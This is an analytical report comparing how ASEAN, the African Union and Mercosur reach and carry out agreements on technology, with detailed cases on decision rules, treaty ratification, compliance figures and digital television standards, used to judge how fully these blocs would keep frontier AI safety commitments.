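# How ASEAN, the African Union and Mercosur have coordinated on technology standards, and what their record predicts for frontier AI safety commitments

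## The three blocs and the AI safety commitments in question

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and Mercosur, the Common Market of the South, are regional blocs whose 71 member states take joint decisions with their neighbours. Over the past three decades the blocs have agreed on rules for telecommunications, personal data and cybersecurity, mostly for technology that companies elsewhere had developed first. The same is true of artificial intelligence, where the most capable models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. Governments in other countries have begun to ask what they could promise, or demand, to make those models safer. How the three blocs handled the earlier technologies is evidence of how fully they would carry out such a promise.

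### Members, purposes and secretariats

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. According to ASEAN's chronology, Brunei Darussalam joined in 1984, Viet Nam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste applied in 2011. ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025) reports that the leaders admitted it as the eleventh member on 26 October 2025. The bloc works on security, trade and social affairs, and its members range from one of the richest states in the world to some of the poorest in Asia.

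That spread of wealth limits the budget of the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta. Every member pays the same contribution, Singapore no more than Laos, so the poorest members in effect set the ceiling. Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 6* (2025) puts the operating budget at around $20 million a year and the staff at about 100 professional officers and 300 support staff, who service more than a thousand meetings a year. The Strategist's *Time to consider refinancing options for the ASEAN secretariat* (2017) gives about the same budget for 2016, so it has hardly changed in nine years. The same article cited an Asian Development Bank Institute projection that by 2030 the work would require 1,620 staff and about $220 million.

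Money explains part of this, but enough of the members also want it this way. Fulcrum's *Is the ASEAN Secretariat Overdue for a Renewed Mandate?* (2022) describes the members as political masters and the Secretariat as their servant, whose staff give meetings facts but no opinions and do not single out a member state in their reports. One result is that no written record shows which government objected to which decision. This makes ASEAN's past agreements harder to study, because a proposal that one member blocked looks much the same on paper as one that nobody pressed. According to ASEAN's summary of the post, the Charter requires the Secretary-General, who serves a single five-year term, to facilitate and monitor the implementation of what members agree. The Secretariat has no power to enforce any of it.

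The African Union includes all 55 African countries and held its first summit in Durban in 2002. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity, which newly independent states had set up in 1963 to end colonial rule and apartheid. Morocco left the older body in 1984 and joined the African Union in 2017 (Lamikanra 2023, *Introduction to the Norms and Institutions of the African Union*). The African Union's stated objectives include faster political and economic integration, the defence of its members' sovereignty and the promotion of common African positions in international negotiations. The last objective matters a good deal for AI because 55 states can agree on a common position without owning any of the technology.

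Heads of state and government make up the Assembly, the AU's supreme organ. The Commission, its administrative wing in Addis Ababa, drafts common positions and strategic plans and coordinates with Africa's smaller regional communities. The AU has stronger formal enforcement powers than ASEAN. The Assembly can impose sanctions on members, and Lamikanra notes that suspension is its usual response when soldiers or others interrupt constitutional rule. However, the AU has never suspended a member for ignoring a rule on technology.

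The Commission is also larger than the ASEAN Secretariat, at least in its organisation chart. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, reports that the Commission's new structure has 1,380 posts, up from 1,244. Many of them are empty. In June 2026 the Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, told member states' ambassadors that the AU was operating with 30% of the staff it required and about a quarter of its global budget, and that 2027 would bring an austerity budget (African Union, 2026). Youssouf was appealing for money, so the percentages are best treated as rough, but members' arrears, which ISS put at almost $85 million in January 2024, suggest that the shortage is real.

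Mercosur is smaller and began as a trade project. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded it in 1991 to build a common market. They later admitted Venezuela and then suspended it. Bolivia became a full member in 2024, with four years to adopt the bloc's existing rules, and official papers still show the transition. The minutes of a June 2025 meeting, Mercosur's *CXXXV Reunión Ordinaria del Grupo Mercado Común* (2025), record four delegations as present and mention Bolivia separately, as taking part under an earlier decision. Six months later, Mercosur's *Comunicado conjunto dos Presidentes dos Estados Partes do MERCOSUL* (2025) lists Bolivia's foreign minister alongside the four presidents.

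Only three Mercosur bodies can take decisions, and all three consist of government representatives. The Secretariat in Montevideo supports them. Under rules that Mercosur adopted in 2007, the Secretariat's Director manages its technical, administrative and financial work, sets priorities in consultation with national coordinators, and submits the draft budget to one of the intergovernmental bodies for approval. In 2004 the Secretariat had 26 staff and an annual budget of about a million dollars.

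None of the three secretariats resembles the European Commission, which proposes laws and can take a member government to court. National ministries and regulators will have to carry out whatever a bloc promises about AI.

### What it means to have no AI champion

An AI champion is a domestic company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the leading edge. None of the 71 states has one, but several have AI model projects, some with public funding and national ambitions, so the premise that there are no champions needs testing.

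Singapore has the best-known case. In December 2023 its government announced a S$70 million programme (roughly US$52 million) to develop language models for the region. The same month, AI Singapore, a national research programme, released the first two SEA-LION models. The larger had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and AI Singapore trained it from scratch on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta used about fifteen trillion for Llama 3, released a few months later. For later versions, AI Singapore instead took open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and trained them further on Southeast Asian text.

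The Brazilian company Maritaca AI made its early Sabiá models in a similar way, by further training Meta's LLaMA on Portuguese. The Brazilian government's 2024 AI plan is far bigger than Singapore's programme, at about R$23 billion over four years. It includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. The money also has to cover worker training, public services and business support, and it does not amount to a frontier laboratory. The South African company Lelapa AI instead built a small model, InkubaLM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, covers five African languages and can run on modest equipment.

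These projects show competence and serve languages that the large developers have served badly. They do not overturn the premise, but they limit what one can infer from it. A team that can retrain an open-weight model for Indonesian or Yoruba has most of the skills needed to remove that model's safeguards, so a state without a national champion may still have developers whom a safety rule ought to reach. The word "home" also matters, because a foreign company can train or run a powerful model in a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. The host government then has legal authority over the building and its power supply, though the company's owners and engineers are elsewhere.

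Ministries, banks and citizens in these states pay for AI services from abroad or use them for free. Some of the states also host data centres. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has become one of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia. The states also supply text and images that developers collect for training, and the workers who sort them. In Nairobi, workers at the outsourcing company Sama labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could build filters against it, and in the Philippines thousands of people have done similar piecework online.

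How much influence these roles confer is disputed. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *Digital Empires*, describes three centres of digital power: an American model led by companies, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one that relies on regulation. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, accepts that this explains why choices made in Washington, Beijing or Brussels have such wide effects, but objects that it presents everyone else mainly as a recipient of European rules, American platforms or Chinese infrastructure. Spiniello argues that a body such as the AU can settle shared priorities among its members before international negotiations reach their final stages. The objection is fair, but these states face many pressures. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, count the reach of EU law, the rivalry between the United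 States and China, and the international AI safety summits among the influences on African policy. A common position carries more weight when others need the market, sites or labour of the states that hold it.

A government with no domestic AI developer can agree to strict safety rules more easily, because no local developers lobby against them. But it also has no developer it can directly order to comply.

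### Standards, norms and laws

People often call everything the blocs produce "standards", even though what governments have committed to varies widely. A technical standard is a specification that lets products work together or lets people measure them in the same way. The A4 standard, for example, lets paper from any mill fit any printer made for that size. A norm of conduct is a shared expectation about behaviour, such as queueing at a bus stop, and people who break it face others' disapproval. A law creates a duty that an authority can enforce, as when the police fine a driver for not wearing a seat belt. These categories can overlap, since a legislature may write a technical standard into a statute, and a manufacturer who then departs from it breaks the law.

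The important distinction in agreements between states is whether they are soft law or binding. Soft law consists of guides, frameworks and declarations that create no legal duty, though states may still follow it. A binding agreement is a treaty or decision that creates legal duties for the states that accept it. The AU has produced both. Its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy is soft law, and its convention on cybersecurity and personal data is a treaty. ASEAN long preferred guides for digital matters, but its negotiators finished a treaty, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, on 29 May 2026, as PortCalls' *ASEAN finalizes agreement to unlock $2T digital economy* (2026) reported.

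Governments can choose between legally binding agreements and political commitments, and a political commitment can be a reasonable choice. ASEAN and China have spent years negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea, and the talks have stalled. An essay in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation bulletin advises ASEAN to stop insisting on a legally binding text, recast the code as a political commitment and pursue narrower practical agreements in the meantime. It argues that a modest agreement achieves more than a strict one that is never concluded. However, a government can drop a political commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A binding treaty is no guarantee either, because it has no effect inside a country until the government ratifies it and, in many cases, writes it into national law.

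### Frontier AI and five kinds of commitment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 is unremarkable now, so a rule that sets its scope by a number, such as the amount of computing used in training, can go out of date within a few years. A frontier AI safety commitment is a promise by a state, bloc or company meant to reduce severe risks from such models. The risks usually considered are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and systems that escape human control.

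Such promises differ enormously in what they demand. They fall into five kinds.

1. Political declarations, in which governments name the risks and endorse principles. A state with no frontier laboratory has to send a delegation and sign.

2. Sharing reports of incidents and threats. The state needs an office that can receive a warning, check it and pass it on, which in practice often means its computer emergency response team (CERT), and it must be willing to disclose its own embarrassments.

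3. Testing and evaluating models. The state needs specialists, computing power and access that a foreign developer has to grant; it can add something of its own by testing models in languages that the developer's staff do not speak.

4. Conditions on AI sold or run on a state's territory, including in its data centres. The state needs a law or a purchasing rule, a regulator able to apply it, and the resolve to turn a product away.

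5. Binding limits on development, such as a ban on training models above a certain capability without approval. The state promises to forbid something that nobody on its soil is doing yet, and to let inspectors confirm this if large data centres are there.

The kinds of commitment describe what a state would have to do, whatever the legal form. For example, two response teams can exchange reports under an informal agreement or a treaty.

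The list runs roughly from easiest to hardest for a country with a frontier laboratory, but the order is different for the members of these blocs. A binding limit on development, which would be the hardest promise for the United States or China, could be among the easier ones for Paraguay or Laos, at least until an investor proposes a very large data centre there. Conditions on sale and use are likely to be harder. To apply them, a government must be ready to deny its own hospitals, banks and software firms a product they want, on the judgement of officials who may never have seen inside the model. It could expect little help from its bloc's secretariat. ASEAN's, for example, has about a hundred professional officers, who already cover every subject on which the members meet, from trade to disaster relief.

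## How to check whether a bloc's decision binds its members

Leaders usually sign a regional rule at a summit near the start of the process that turns it into law, and many rules get no further. To find out whether a rule binds a particular member, a reader has to check the text for its legal form and the conditions for it to take effect, look up which states have ratified or incorporated it, and then search the member's own statutes. It also helps to know whether another member could bring a complaint and whether any has.

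Suppose one government proposes that any company offering a frontier AI model in the region must report serious safety incidents to the national response team. This fairly modest proposal would face different obstacles in each bloc.

### ASEAN

The draft would probably start with the senior officials who prepare the meetings of ASEAN's digital ministers, then go to the ministers, the council that oversees economic cooperation and finally the leaders. A single government can hold it up at any of these stages, because Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. A delegation can stall the draft without a formal veto by saying that its government needs more time, and the draft may never return to the agenda.

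Article 20 also lets the leaders decide how to settle a specific matter when consensus fails. The Charter does not exempt that decision from the consensus rule, so the leaders would normally need consensus to set consensus aside, and a single member could still veto it. ASEAN has occasionally found other ways around a veto. In October 2021, its foreign ministers kept Myanmar's military ruler out of that month's summit by concluding that there was no consensus to invite a political representative from Myanmar. The junta's objection did not change the outcome.

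For the implementation of economic commitments only, Article 21 offers more flexibility through the "ASEAN minus X" formula, which lets members that are ready go ahead and the others join later. All members must first agree to use the formula, so a government can still block the others, although one that only wants to stay out itself has little reason to. The Charter's annex, as reprinted by ASEAN in January 2026, places the digital ministers in the organisation's economic branch and the ministers for defence and transnational crime in its political and security branch. A government that wanted to use the formula for an AI incident rule would therefore do well to present the rule as a condition of digital trade, because the formula might not be available for a rule presented as protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

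If the members choose a treaty, its text determines how many of them must ratify before it takes effect. ASEAN's 2002 agreement on smoke from forest fires needed six ratifications and entered into force in 2003. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify until 2014, so the agreement was in force for eleven years without binding the state whose conduct mattered most. An AI treaty could have the same gap if the member with the largest data centres did not ratify.

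Once a state has ratified, Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter obliges it to take all necessary measures, including legislation, but officials from other members are reluctant to complain when it does not. Article 2 commits all members to non-interference in each other's internal affairs, and a government can easily describe its regulator's never investigating an AI company as an internal affair. Cases of serious non-compliance go to the members' leaders for decision. These include the leader of the government at fault, and the Charter makes no provision for that government to step aside.

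ASEAN has a much stronger procedure for its economic agreements, at least on paper. Its 2004 Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism borrowed heavily from the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member can ask for a panel, and the losing side can appeal. Senior economic officials adopt the result unless they all agree to reject it, so the losing government cannot block the ruling alone. A 2019 protocol revised the procedure and took effect in 2022. No member is known to have used either version. When the Philippines objected to Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes in 2008, it went to the WTO, and Viet Nam did the same in 2015 over Indonesian duties on steel. Both complainants won on important points. ASEAN governments will evidently sue one another, but they have preferred a forum with experienced staff and a body of past rulings, and AI safety has no such forum.

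The lack of cases also means that no judge has assessed how well members comply, so the available figures come from ASEAN's own counts. At the end of 2015, ASEAN reported that members had carried out 93% of the measures in their plan for an economic community. That figure is often quoted, usually without mentioning that it covers a shortened list of 506 high-priority measures. On the full list of 611, the rate was about 80%. A mid-term review of the next plan, published in 2021, counted about 54% of some 1,700 action lines as complete. The two plans are hard to compare, and many of the items were studies, meetings or guidelines. None of these percentages measures how often companies or officials in member states did what an ASEAN agreement required.

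### The African Union

The African Union can outvote a reluctant member. Under Article 7 of its Constitutive Act, the Assembly decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the 55 member states (37 votes). Procedural matters need only a simple majority. Leaders seldom vote on policy, but the possibility of a vote weakens the bargaining position of a government that stands alone.

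The proposal on AI incidents would go from experts to a committee of the responsible ministers, then to the ambassadors in Addis Ababa and the foreign ministers, and finally to the Assembly. If it were a treaty, a committee of justice ministers would also check the legal text. It could stall at any of these meetings, often for lack of money or a translated text, but proposals more often fail after them.

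Whether a measure adopted by the African Union Assembly binds member states depends largely on its type. The Assembly's rules of procedure distinguish regulations, which apply in all member states, from directives, which bind states to an objective but let them choose the means. Recommendations, declarations and resolutions are not binding. In practice, the Assembly labels most of what it adopts simply "decisions", and lawyers can disagree about how much a given decision requires. A treaty is clearer, but any government can decline to ratify it, even one that voted in favour.

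Two agreements from early 2018 show how much ratification can vary. At a summit in Kigali that March, 44 governments signed the agreement for an African Continental Free Trade Area, which needed 22 ratifications and took effect fourteen months later. Many of the same governments also signed a protocol on the free movement of people, which needed only 15 ratifications, but by 2024 only four states had ratified it. The delegations, summit and legal procedure were the same, so procedure cannot explain the difference. Governments expected to gain from trade and feared the politics of migration. The convention on cybersecurity and personal data falls between the two, having taken almost nine years from adoption to enter into force.

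The average delay before AU treaties enter into force is not very informative. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights took five years and now binds every member except Morocco, while other treaties still lack the required number of ratifications after more than a decade. A forecast about AI is better based on treaties that placed similar burdens on similar ministries.

For ordinary decisions, the best-known evidence is *The Imperative to Strengthen Our Union*, a report that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, presented to fellow leaders in January 2017. Kagame observed that the Assembly had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions and that there was no easy way to determine how many had been implemented. The report therefore doesn't show that members ignore most decisions, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they do. The failure to keep count is in some ways worse, because a government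 that breaks its promise runs little risk of anyone noticing.

A more dramatic figure comes from a February 2024 speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, who told the Assembly that 93% of the decisions of the previous three years had not been implemented. He did not explain how the Commission had counted, and a decision to hold a conference may have counted the same as a decision to end a war. Faki was also scolding the audience, as Kagame had done, so he had a strong reason to choose the starkest figure available. The figure is evidence that the AU's most senior official thought compliance was very poor, but it is too unreliable to use as the actual rate of non-implementation.

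Article 23 of the African Union's Constitutive Act allows the Assembly to impose severe penalties on a state that ignores the Union's decisions, such as cutting its transport and communications links with other members. The Act also provides for a Court of Justice to interpret it, but that court has never opened, so the Assembly settles questions of interpretation by a two-thirds vote. The Union's existing court, in Arusha, hears human rights cases. An African government whose neighbour ignored a duty to report AI incidents would therefore have to take the matter to other politicians rather than a court.

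### Mercosur

Of the three blocs, Mercosur has the strictest rules on who must agree. Article 37 of the *Protocolo de Ouro Preto*, the 1994 treaty that set up its institutions, requires consensus with every member state present, so a government can block a decision by not attending. The same treaty makes the decisions of all three of Mercosur's decision-making bodies binding on its members, which seems closer to the European Union's approach than to ASEAN's.

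The obligation is weaker than it sounds because one member can delay a rule for all of them. Article 42 requires members to incorporate the rules into national law "where necessary", using each country's normal procedure. Under Article 40, each government notifies the Secretariat in Montevideo once it has incorporated a rule. When every government has done so, the Secretariat informs them all, and the rule enters into force everywhere 30 days later. Brazil could put the AI incident rule into its own law within a month, but it would still not be in force as a Mercosur rule if Paraguay's congress had not voted.

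Ventura's *Asimetrías cruzadas o cubismo normativo* describes this procedure as more complicated than the one for an ordinary treaty that a member signs on its own. Ventura, who advised the Secretariat on law, compares the member states to the two-faced god Janus because their representatives write a rule together and can then obstruct it back in their capitals. Ventura thinks differences between the four founders' constitutions explain less of the delay than people suppose. Argentina's constitution allows the rules of a supranational body to take precedence over national statutes, and Paraguay's accepts a supranational legal order, but neither country had used these provisions for Mercosur. Argentina could hardly have done so, since its clause requires a supranational body and reciprocal treatment, and Mercosur offered neither.

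Some rules can skip some of these steps. Members can agree that a rule about the bloc's internal workings needs no incorporation, and a member whose law already contains a rule's substance need not legislate again. Members can also sign a separate treaty whose terms let the first two or three states to ratify it start without the rest.

*Empty promises and nonincorporation in Mercosur* (Arnold, 2016) gives the best public estimate of compliance. It found, using data on 1,033 policies, that members incorporate only about two-thirds of the policies they adopt. The share of rules in force can be much smaller, because one country's failure to incorporate a rule can suspend it for every member. If four governments each incorporated two-thirds of the rules, independently of one another, all four would incorporate the same rule only about 20% of the time (two-thirds to the fourth power). The real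 share is surely higher, since governments tend to neglect the same difficult rules and some rules do not need all four.

Mercosur compiles more exact figures but does not publish them all. In October 2024 its working group on incorporation reviewed an index of the rules in force and another of each member's record. The published minutes (Mercosur 2024) mention both indices but omit their values. They do report that since the group's previous ordinary meeting, Argentina had reported incorporating 37 rules, Brazil 31, Uruguay 19 and Paraguay 5. The Secretariat also keeps a list of rules that only one member has yet to incorporate, and a confidential list of rules that no member has incorporated five years after their adoption. Researchers can therefore find out which rules are nearly in force, but cannot easily find out which ones no member has incorporated.

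Arnold attributes the missing third to governments that get a reward for signing, such as good publicity or a partner's goodwill, and then avoid incorporation when they expect it to be expensive. Arnold argues that Mercosur's design makes this easier because a policy takes legal effect only when the last state incorporates it. A government that dislikes a rule can sign it and then wait, while the others do the same. This seems to me the most worrying finding for AI, because summits offer plenty of publicity for signing.

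Mercosur's members have at least used their dispute system. Under the *Protocolo de Olivos*, signed in 2002, a complaint that negotiation does not settle goes to a tribunal of three arbitrators, and a permanent tribunal in Asunción can review its rulings on points of law. Arbitrators have issued about a dozen first-instance awards since 1999, most of them under an earlier protocol. In one case, Argentina, which had pesticides to sell, complained that Brazil had left five Mercosur rules on pesticides out of its national law for years. In 2002 the arbitrators found Brazil in breach and gave it 120 days to act. A member that breaks a promise to legislate can therefore face arbitration, provided that another member cares enough to bring the case.

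Companies and citizens can bring a case only by persuading a government to adopt their complaint, and, as Ventura notes, a citizen can never use the system against their own state. A government cannot use it against a company either. If an American developer failed to report an incident in Uruguay, a case against the developer could proceed only under Uruguayan law, and a Uruguayan judge could apply the Mercosur rule only after Uruguay had incorporated it into national law.

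Mercosur's members have gone further than arbitration once, in December 2016, when the four founders suspended Venezuela on the ground that it had missed its deadline for adopting the bloc's rules. This is the clearest case in any of the three blocs of a member losing its rights for failing to legislate. It is hard to treat as a precedent because the founders had not adopted many of the same rules themselves, and most of their governments by then wanted Venezuela out for political reasons.

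### The Montevideo summit of December 2026

Mercosur decides by consensus, and when its presidents met in Montevideo on 4 December 2026, they failed to settle whether members may negotiate trade agreements on their own. The question is old. According to the Catholic University of Uruguay's *Informe Integracion Economica Nro 16*, an earlier Uruguayan government had already completed a feasibility study for an agreement with China and applied to join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact.

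Argentina and Uruguay want each government to be free to pursue an opportunity when the others hesitate. Xinhua's *Resumen* (2026) reported that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed that members act together where their priorities coincide and separately where they do not, with clauses that would let the others join an agreement later. This resembles ASEAN minus X, except that members would not all have to agree before using it. Uruguay's president, Yamandú Orsi, made a milder case for flexibility, asking for alternatives that would not endanger integration.

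Brazil objects because Mercosur is meant to be a customs union, whose members charge a common tariff on imports from outside. If Argentina lowered its tariffs for the United States alone, American goods could enter through Buenos Aires and travel on to São Paulo. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit that partners could not offer others access to the Brazilian market without Brazil in the talks. Paraguay sided with Brazil, arguing that the members bargain better together. The day before, Brazil's foreign minister had called the separate talks a "unilateral erosion" of the bloc (Chu, 2026, *Cumbre del Mercosur*).

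The law is less settled than Brazil's tone implied. In Decision 32/00, adopted in 2000, the members reaffirmed their commitment to negotiate jointly any agreement giving tariff preferences to outsiders. Uruguay argued in 2021 that the decision was not in force because the members had never incorporated it. Defenders of joint negotiation reply that the duty follows from the founding treaty, which provides for a common trade policy. A quarter of a century after the decision, the members still disagree about whether this commitment, one of the bloc's central ones, binds them.

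The joint communiqué mentions none of this. *Comunicado do Mercosul deixa de fora divergência entre Lula e Milei* (Kusumoto, 2026) reports that it stressed integration and a common negotiating agenda, and Brasil de Fato's *Comunicado final do Mercosul deixa de fora divergência sobre acordos individuais* (2026) adds that it supported an end to trade barriers inside the bloc. Anyone who read only the official text would think the meeting had been amicable. Mercosur's presidents, unlike ASEAN's officials, quarrel in public, so speeches and press reports reveal disagreements that the communiqué omits.

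The need for consensus kept the summit from changing the rule without preventing members from breaking it. Milei said Argentina would never accept a veto over agreements it chose to sign. Lula replied that Argentina and Uruguay were crossing a red line and that Brazil would now negotiate individually too (Europa Press, *Mercosur cierra su cumbre sin consenso sobre los acuerdos individuales*, 2026). He also promised to propose a review of the rules that determine where a product comes from, and more customs checks at the borders. These measures would hurt Argentine exporters, and the threat of them is probably a stronger restraint than anything in the Ouro Preto Protocol. For now, the members have set up a working group, and Caras y Caretas' *Cumbre del Mercosur* quotes Uruguay's foreign minister as saying nobody had proposed leaving. Argentina, the member most impatient with the existing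 rules, chairs the bloc for the first half of 2027.

### Whether consensus is to blame

Critics of consensus say that the least willing member sets the level of every agreement. Other governments anticipate that member's objection and weaken the draft before anyone raises it, so a list of blocked proposals understates the damage. The rule is also very hard to change, because any amendment to ASEAN's Charter needs consensus among the leaders and then ratification by every member. In printings of the Charter since 2007, ASEAN has recorded updates only to the annexes.

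The defence of consensus is that no stricter rule would have kept such different countries together. Angeles and Yusingco argue in *ASEAN Charter* that consensus and non-interference, the two principles critics most often attack, explain why ASEAN is so resilient. Its members include an absolute monarchy, republics and states under military or one-party rule. Viet Nam and Myanmar might never have joined in the 1990s if a majority could have imposed rules on other members. Consensus also lets a cautious government begin with a guide or a pilot scheme and accept duties later, when it has the staff to carry them out. And because no government is outvoted, each has less excuse for ignoring what was agreed.

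I find the defence of consensus persuasive about membership but much less so about compliance. Mercosur's governments consent to every rule and still fail to incorporate about a third of them into national law. The African Union allows majority votes, and its leaders complain of even worse compliance. Neither way of voting seems to produce compliance by itself, and the AU's free trade and free movement texts had very different results under the same procedure. Success has more often depended on whether a government, or an industry behind it, stood to lose something if the rule lapsed, as Argentina's pesticide makers did. It is less obvious who in Southeast Asia, Africa or South America would go to a tribunal because a neighbour had failed to pass on a report about an AI model.

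## The record on telecommunications: television standards, equipment approval and roaming

Between 2006 and 2013, governments in Southeast Asia, southern Africa and South America had to choose a system for digital television, and none of them had invented one. Europe, Japan and the United States offered rival standards and sent diplomats, engineers and lenders to promote them. The three regions therefore faced nearly the same choice. Their records on equipment approval and roaming prices are more mixed. Coordinating on those required regulators, phone companies and sometimes treasuries to give up money or control, which agreeing on a television standard mostly did not.

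### Why neighbours gain from a shared television standard

A digital television standard specifies how a transmitter compresses pictures and sound and sends the data over a radio channel, so that a receiver built to the same standard can reverse each step. Europe's DVB-T and Japan's ISDB-T both spread the data over thousands of narrow carrier waves, which stops echoes from hills and buildings from ruining the picture, but a receiver made only for one cannot decode the other. ISDB-T divides each channel into 13 segments, and a broadcaster can reserve one of them for broadcasts to phones. A later European version, DVB-T2, fits more data into the same channel. Mexico and parts of Central America adopted the American standard, ATSC.

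The main gain from agreeing on a television standard is cheaper receivers. A manufacturer designs the chip and software once and recovers the cost from every box it sells, so a country of three million people does better to buy what its larger neighbours buy. South American countries had already learned this with colour television. Santa recalls in *With a reversal of Uruguay, Colombia isolated?* that Argentina and Uruguay chose a German colour system in the late 1970s, while most of the continent took the American one. Viewers in the two countries paid more for sets, and those they brought in from other countries did not work.

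Preventing interference is a weaker reason that advocates give for a common standard. Two transmitters on the same frequency near a border can spoil each other's pictures whichever standards they use, and governments can prevent this by agreeing on frequencies, power and aerial direction. States did so for Europe, Africa and parts of the Middle East in the Geneva 2006 agreement (GE06), negotiated under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The agreement assigned channels to each country and let a government use a different system in its channels, provided that the system caused no more interference than the planned one and the government claimed no more protection for it. A government could therefore depart from its region's choice without causing its neighbours more interference than the plan allowed.

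According to Badillo Matos (2012), in *Economía política de los estándares de televisión digital*, many assessments rated the three main standards as equivalent, and Argentina's communications secretariat conceded in a 2006 resolution that technical evaluation would not carry the most weight. Governments could therefore choose on price or on what the sellers offered with the technology.

### ASEAN and the Philippine exception

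ASEAN's information ministers endorsed DVB-T in Jakarta in May 2007, on the grounds that it was the most widely adopted standard and offered the greatest economies of scale. Their joint statement, ASEAN (2007), also recorded that the Philippines was still testing its options. The ministers took note of a proposal to end analogue broadcasts by 2015, subject to each country's ability to do so. Countries could therefore depart from both the common standard and the common date from the start.

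Officials then agreed on shared specifications for a set-top box, which lets an old television show digital programmes, according to Singapore's media regulator, IMDA (2008). Supporters expected a shared box to lower prices. Much of the published case for this comes from DVB, the industry group behind the standard, which had an obvious interest in making that case.

The Philippine regulator found the opposite on price. ABU's *Philippines' NTC endorses Japan's digital TV standard* (2011) quoted the regulator's deputy commissioner as saying that both systems met the technical criteria, but a Japanese-standard box cost $20 and a European one $40. The regulator estimated that 14 million households used analogue sets, so one box each would have cost them $280 million more under the European standard. These were prices at a single moment, and the European one was for the newer DVB-T2, which was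 likely to get cheaper as more countries bought it. But the difference was hard to ignore for a government that had to justify the expense to poor households.

The country's geography and history made leaving even easier. The Philippines has no land border with another ASEAN member, so few viewers would lose a neighbour's broadcasts. It also inherited six-megahertz channels from American television. Japan and Brazil use the same width, while most of the Philippines' neighbours use wider channels.

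ASEAN did not try to stop the Philippines from adopting Japan's ISDB-T standard. When officials met in Quezon City in March 2011, they noted the Philippine regulator's announcement and went on to finalise their guidelines for the switch to digital, according to ASEAN (2011). A Philippine official, Herminio Coloma, said the following year that members were free to adopt whatever standard suited them. President Benigno Aquino approved ISDB-T in 2013, after a review he had ordered. The headline of The Japan Times' report, *Philippines adopts Japanese digital TV standard, joining rest of ASEAN* (2013), was wrong, because the decision set the Philippines apart from the rest of ASEAN.

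The others stayed with the European family and moved to DVB-T2, as ASEAN (2010) had encouraged them to. At least five members missed the 2015 date for ending analogue television. Singapore switched off at the start of 2019, Malaysia later that year and Viet Nam at the end of 2020, and Indonesia began its main switch-off in November 2022. The Philippines, which had also aimed for 2015, was still broadcasting in analogue in 2025. Nine of the ten members had kept to the common standard, but meeting the date required each of them to get set-top boxes into millions of homes.

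### Southern Africa and Botswana

The African Union did not choose a television standard for the continent. In southern Africa, the decision was made by the Southern African Development Community (SADC), one of the smaller regional communities with which the AU works. Ministers from its 15 members decided in November 2010 that states "should adopt" DVB-T2. The text, reproduced in Digital TV News' *SADC ICT ministers adopt DVB-T2 for digital terrestrial* (2010), let states that had started with DVB-T continue and migrate later, and allowed any other standard that complied with the Geneva agreement.

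According to McLeod's *Botswana launches digital TV* (2013), South Africa spent a year with its neighbours considering alternatives to the European standard before it settled on DVB-T2. Most of SADC followed, except Angola and Botswana. Japan and Brazil had lobbied hard against the adoption of DVB-T2. Panorama Audiovisual's *El ISDB-T comienza a tomar posiciones frente al DVB en África* (2013) reported that Brazil's foreign ministry and the Japanese government had spent more than two years trying to influence Botswana's decision.

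Botswana's announcement drew sharp criticism from a regional industry body. In ITWeb Africa's *Botswana adopts ISDB-T digital TV standard*, one critic said that DVB-T needed less transmitter power and carried 2% more data, though viewers would not notice a difference that small. Botswana's minister, Mokgweetsi Masisi, replied that the choice followed a thorough evaluation. The commercial objection was more serious. Botswana, a country of about two million people, uses eight-megahertz channels, so it could not simply import the boxes that factories were making for Brazil's six-megahertz channels.

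The choice did Botswana very little diplomatic harm. At a ministerial meeting in May 2013, a few months after the choice became public, a speaker praised Botswana, Angola and South Africa for their work on a joint project office for digital television, according to SADC's *Media Statement 23 May 2013 Maseru Lesotho* (2013). Two months later Botswana began digital broadcasts, ahead of South Africa.

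### How Brazil's version spread through South America

Brazil first meant to develop its own standard. Badillo Matos describes how the government of Fernando Henrique Cardoso let broadcasters and their engineers lead the evaluation, which favoured the Japanese system in 2000, and then put off a decision. Lula's first government revived the national project and paid universities to work on it. In April 2006 Brazil and Japan agreed on a compromise. Brazil would adopt ISDB-T without paying royalties, add newer video compression and include Ginga, Brazilian software for interactive programmes.

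The result suited broadcasters because ISDB-T could send programmes to phones within an ordinary television channel. The European system at the time needed separate frequencies, and phone companies might have won the licences for them. The network Globo campaigned for the Japanese standard, which kept mobile television under the control of existing stations. Brazil had also hoped for new industry, and American diplomatic cables reported European and Japanese offers of a semiconductor plant. It got a smaller project, a Toshiba joint venture to design chips, with an investment of $4 million.

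Brazil then promoted the standard to its neighbours, with Japanese funding. Peru adopted it in April 2009. Argentina followed that August, dropping the American standard that an earlier government had chosen in 1998. Chile and Venezuela adopted it within weeks, and Paraguay in June 2010. DiBEG, the Japanese group promoting the standard, listed Bolivia as an adopter at the end of 2010, although Badillo Matos dates Bolivia's decision to March 2011.

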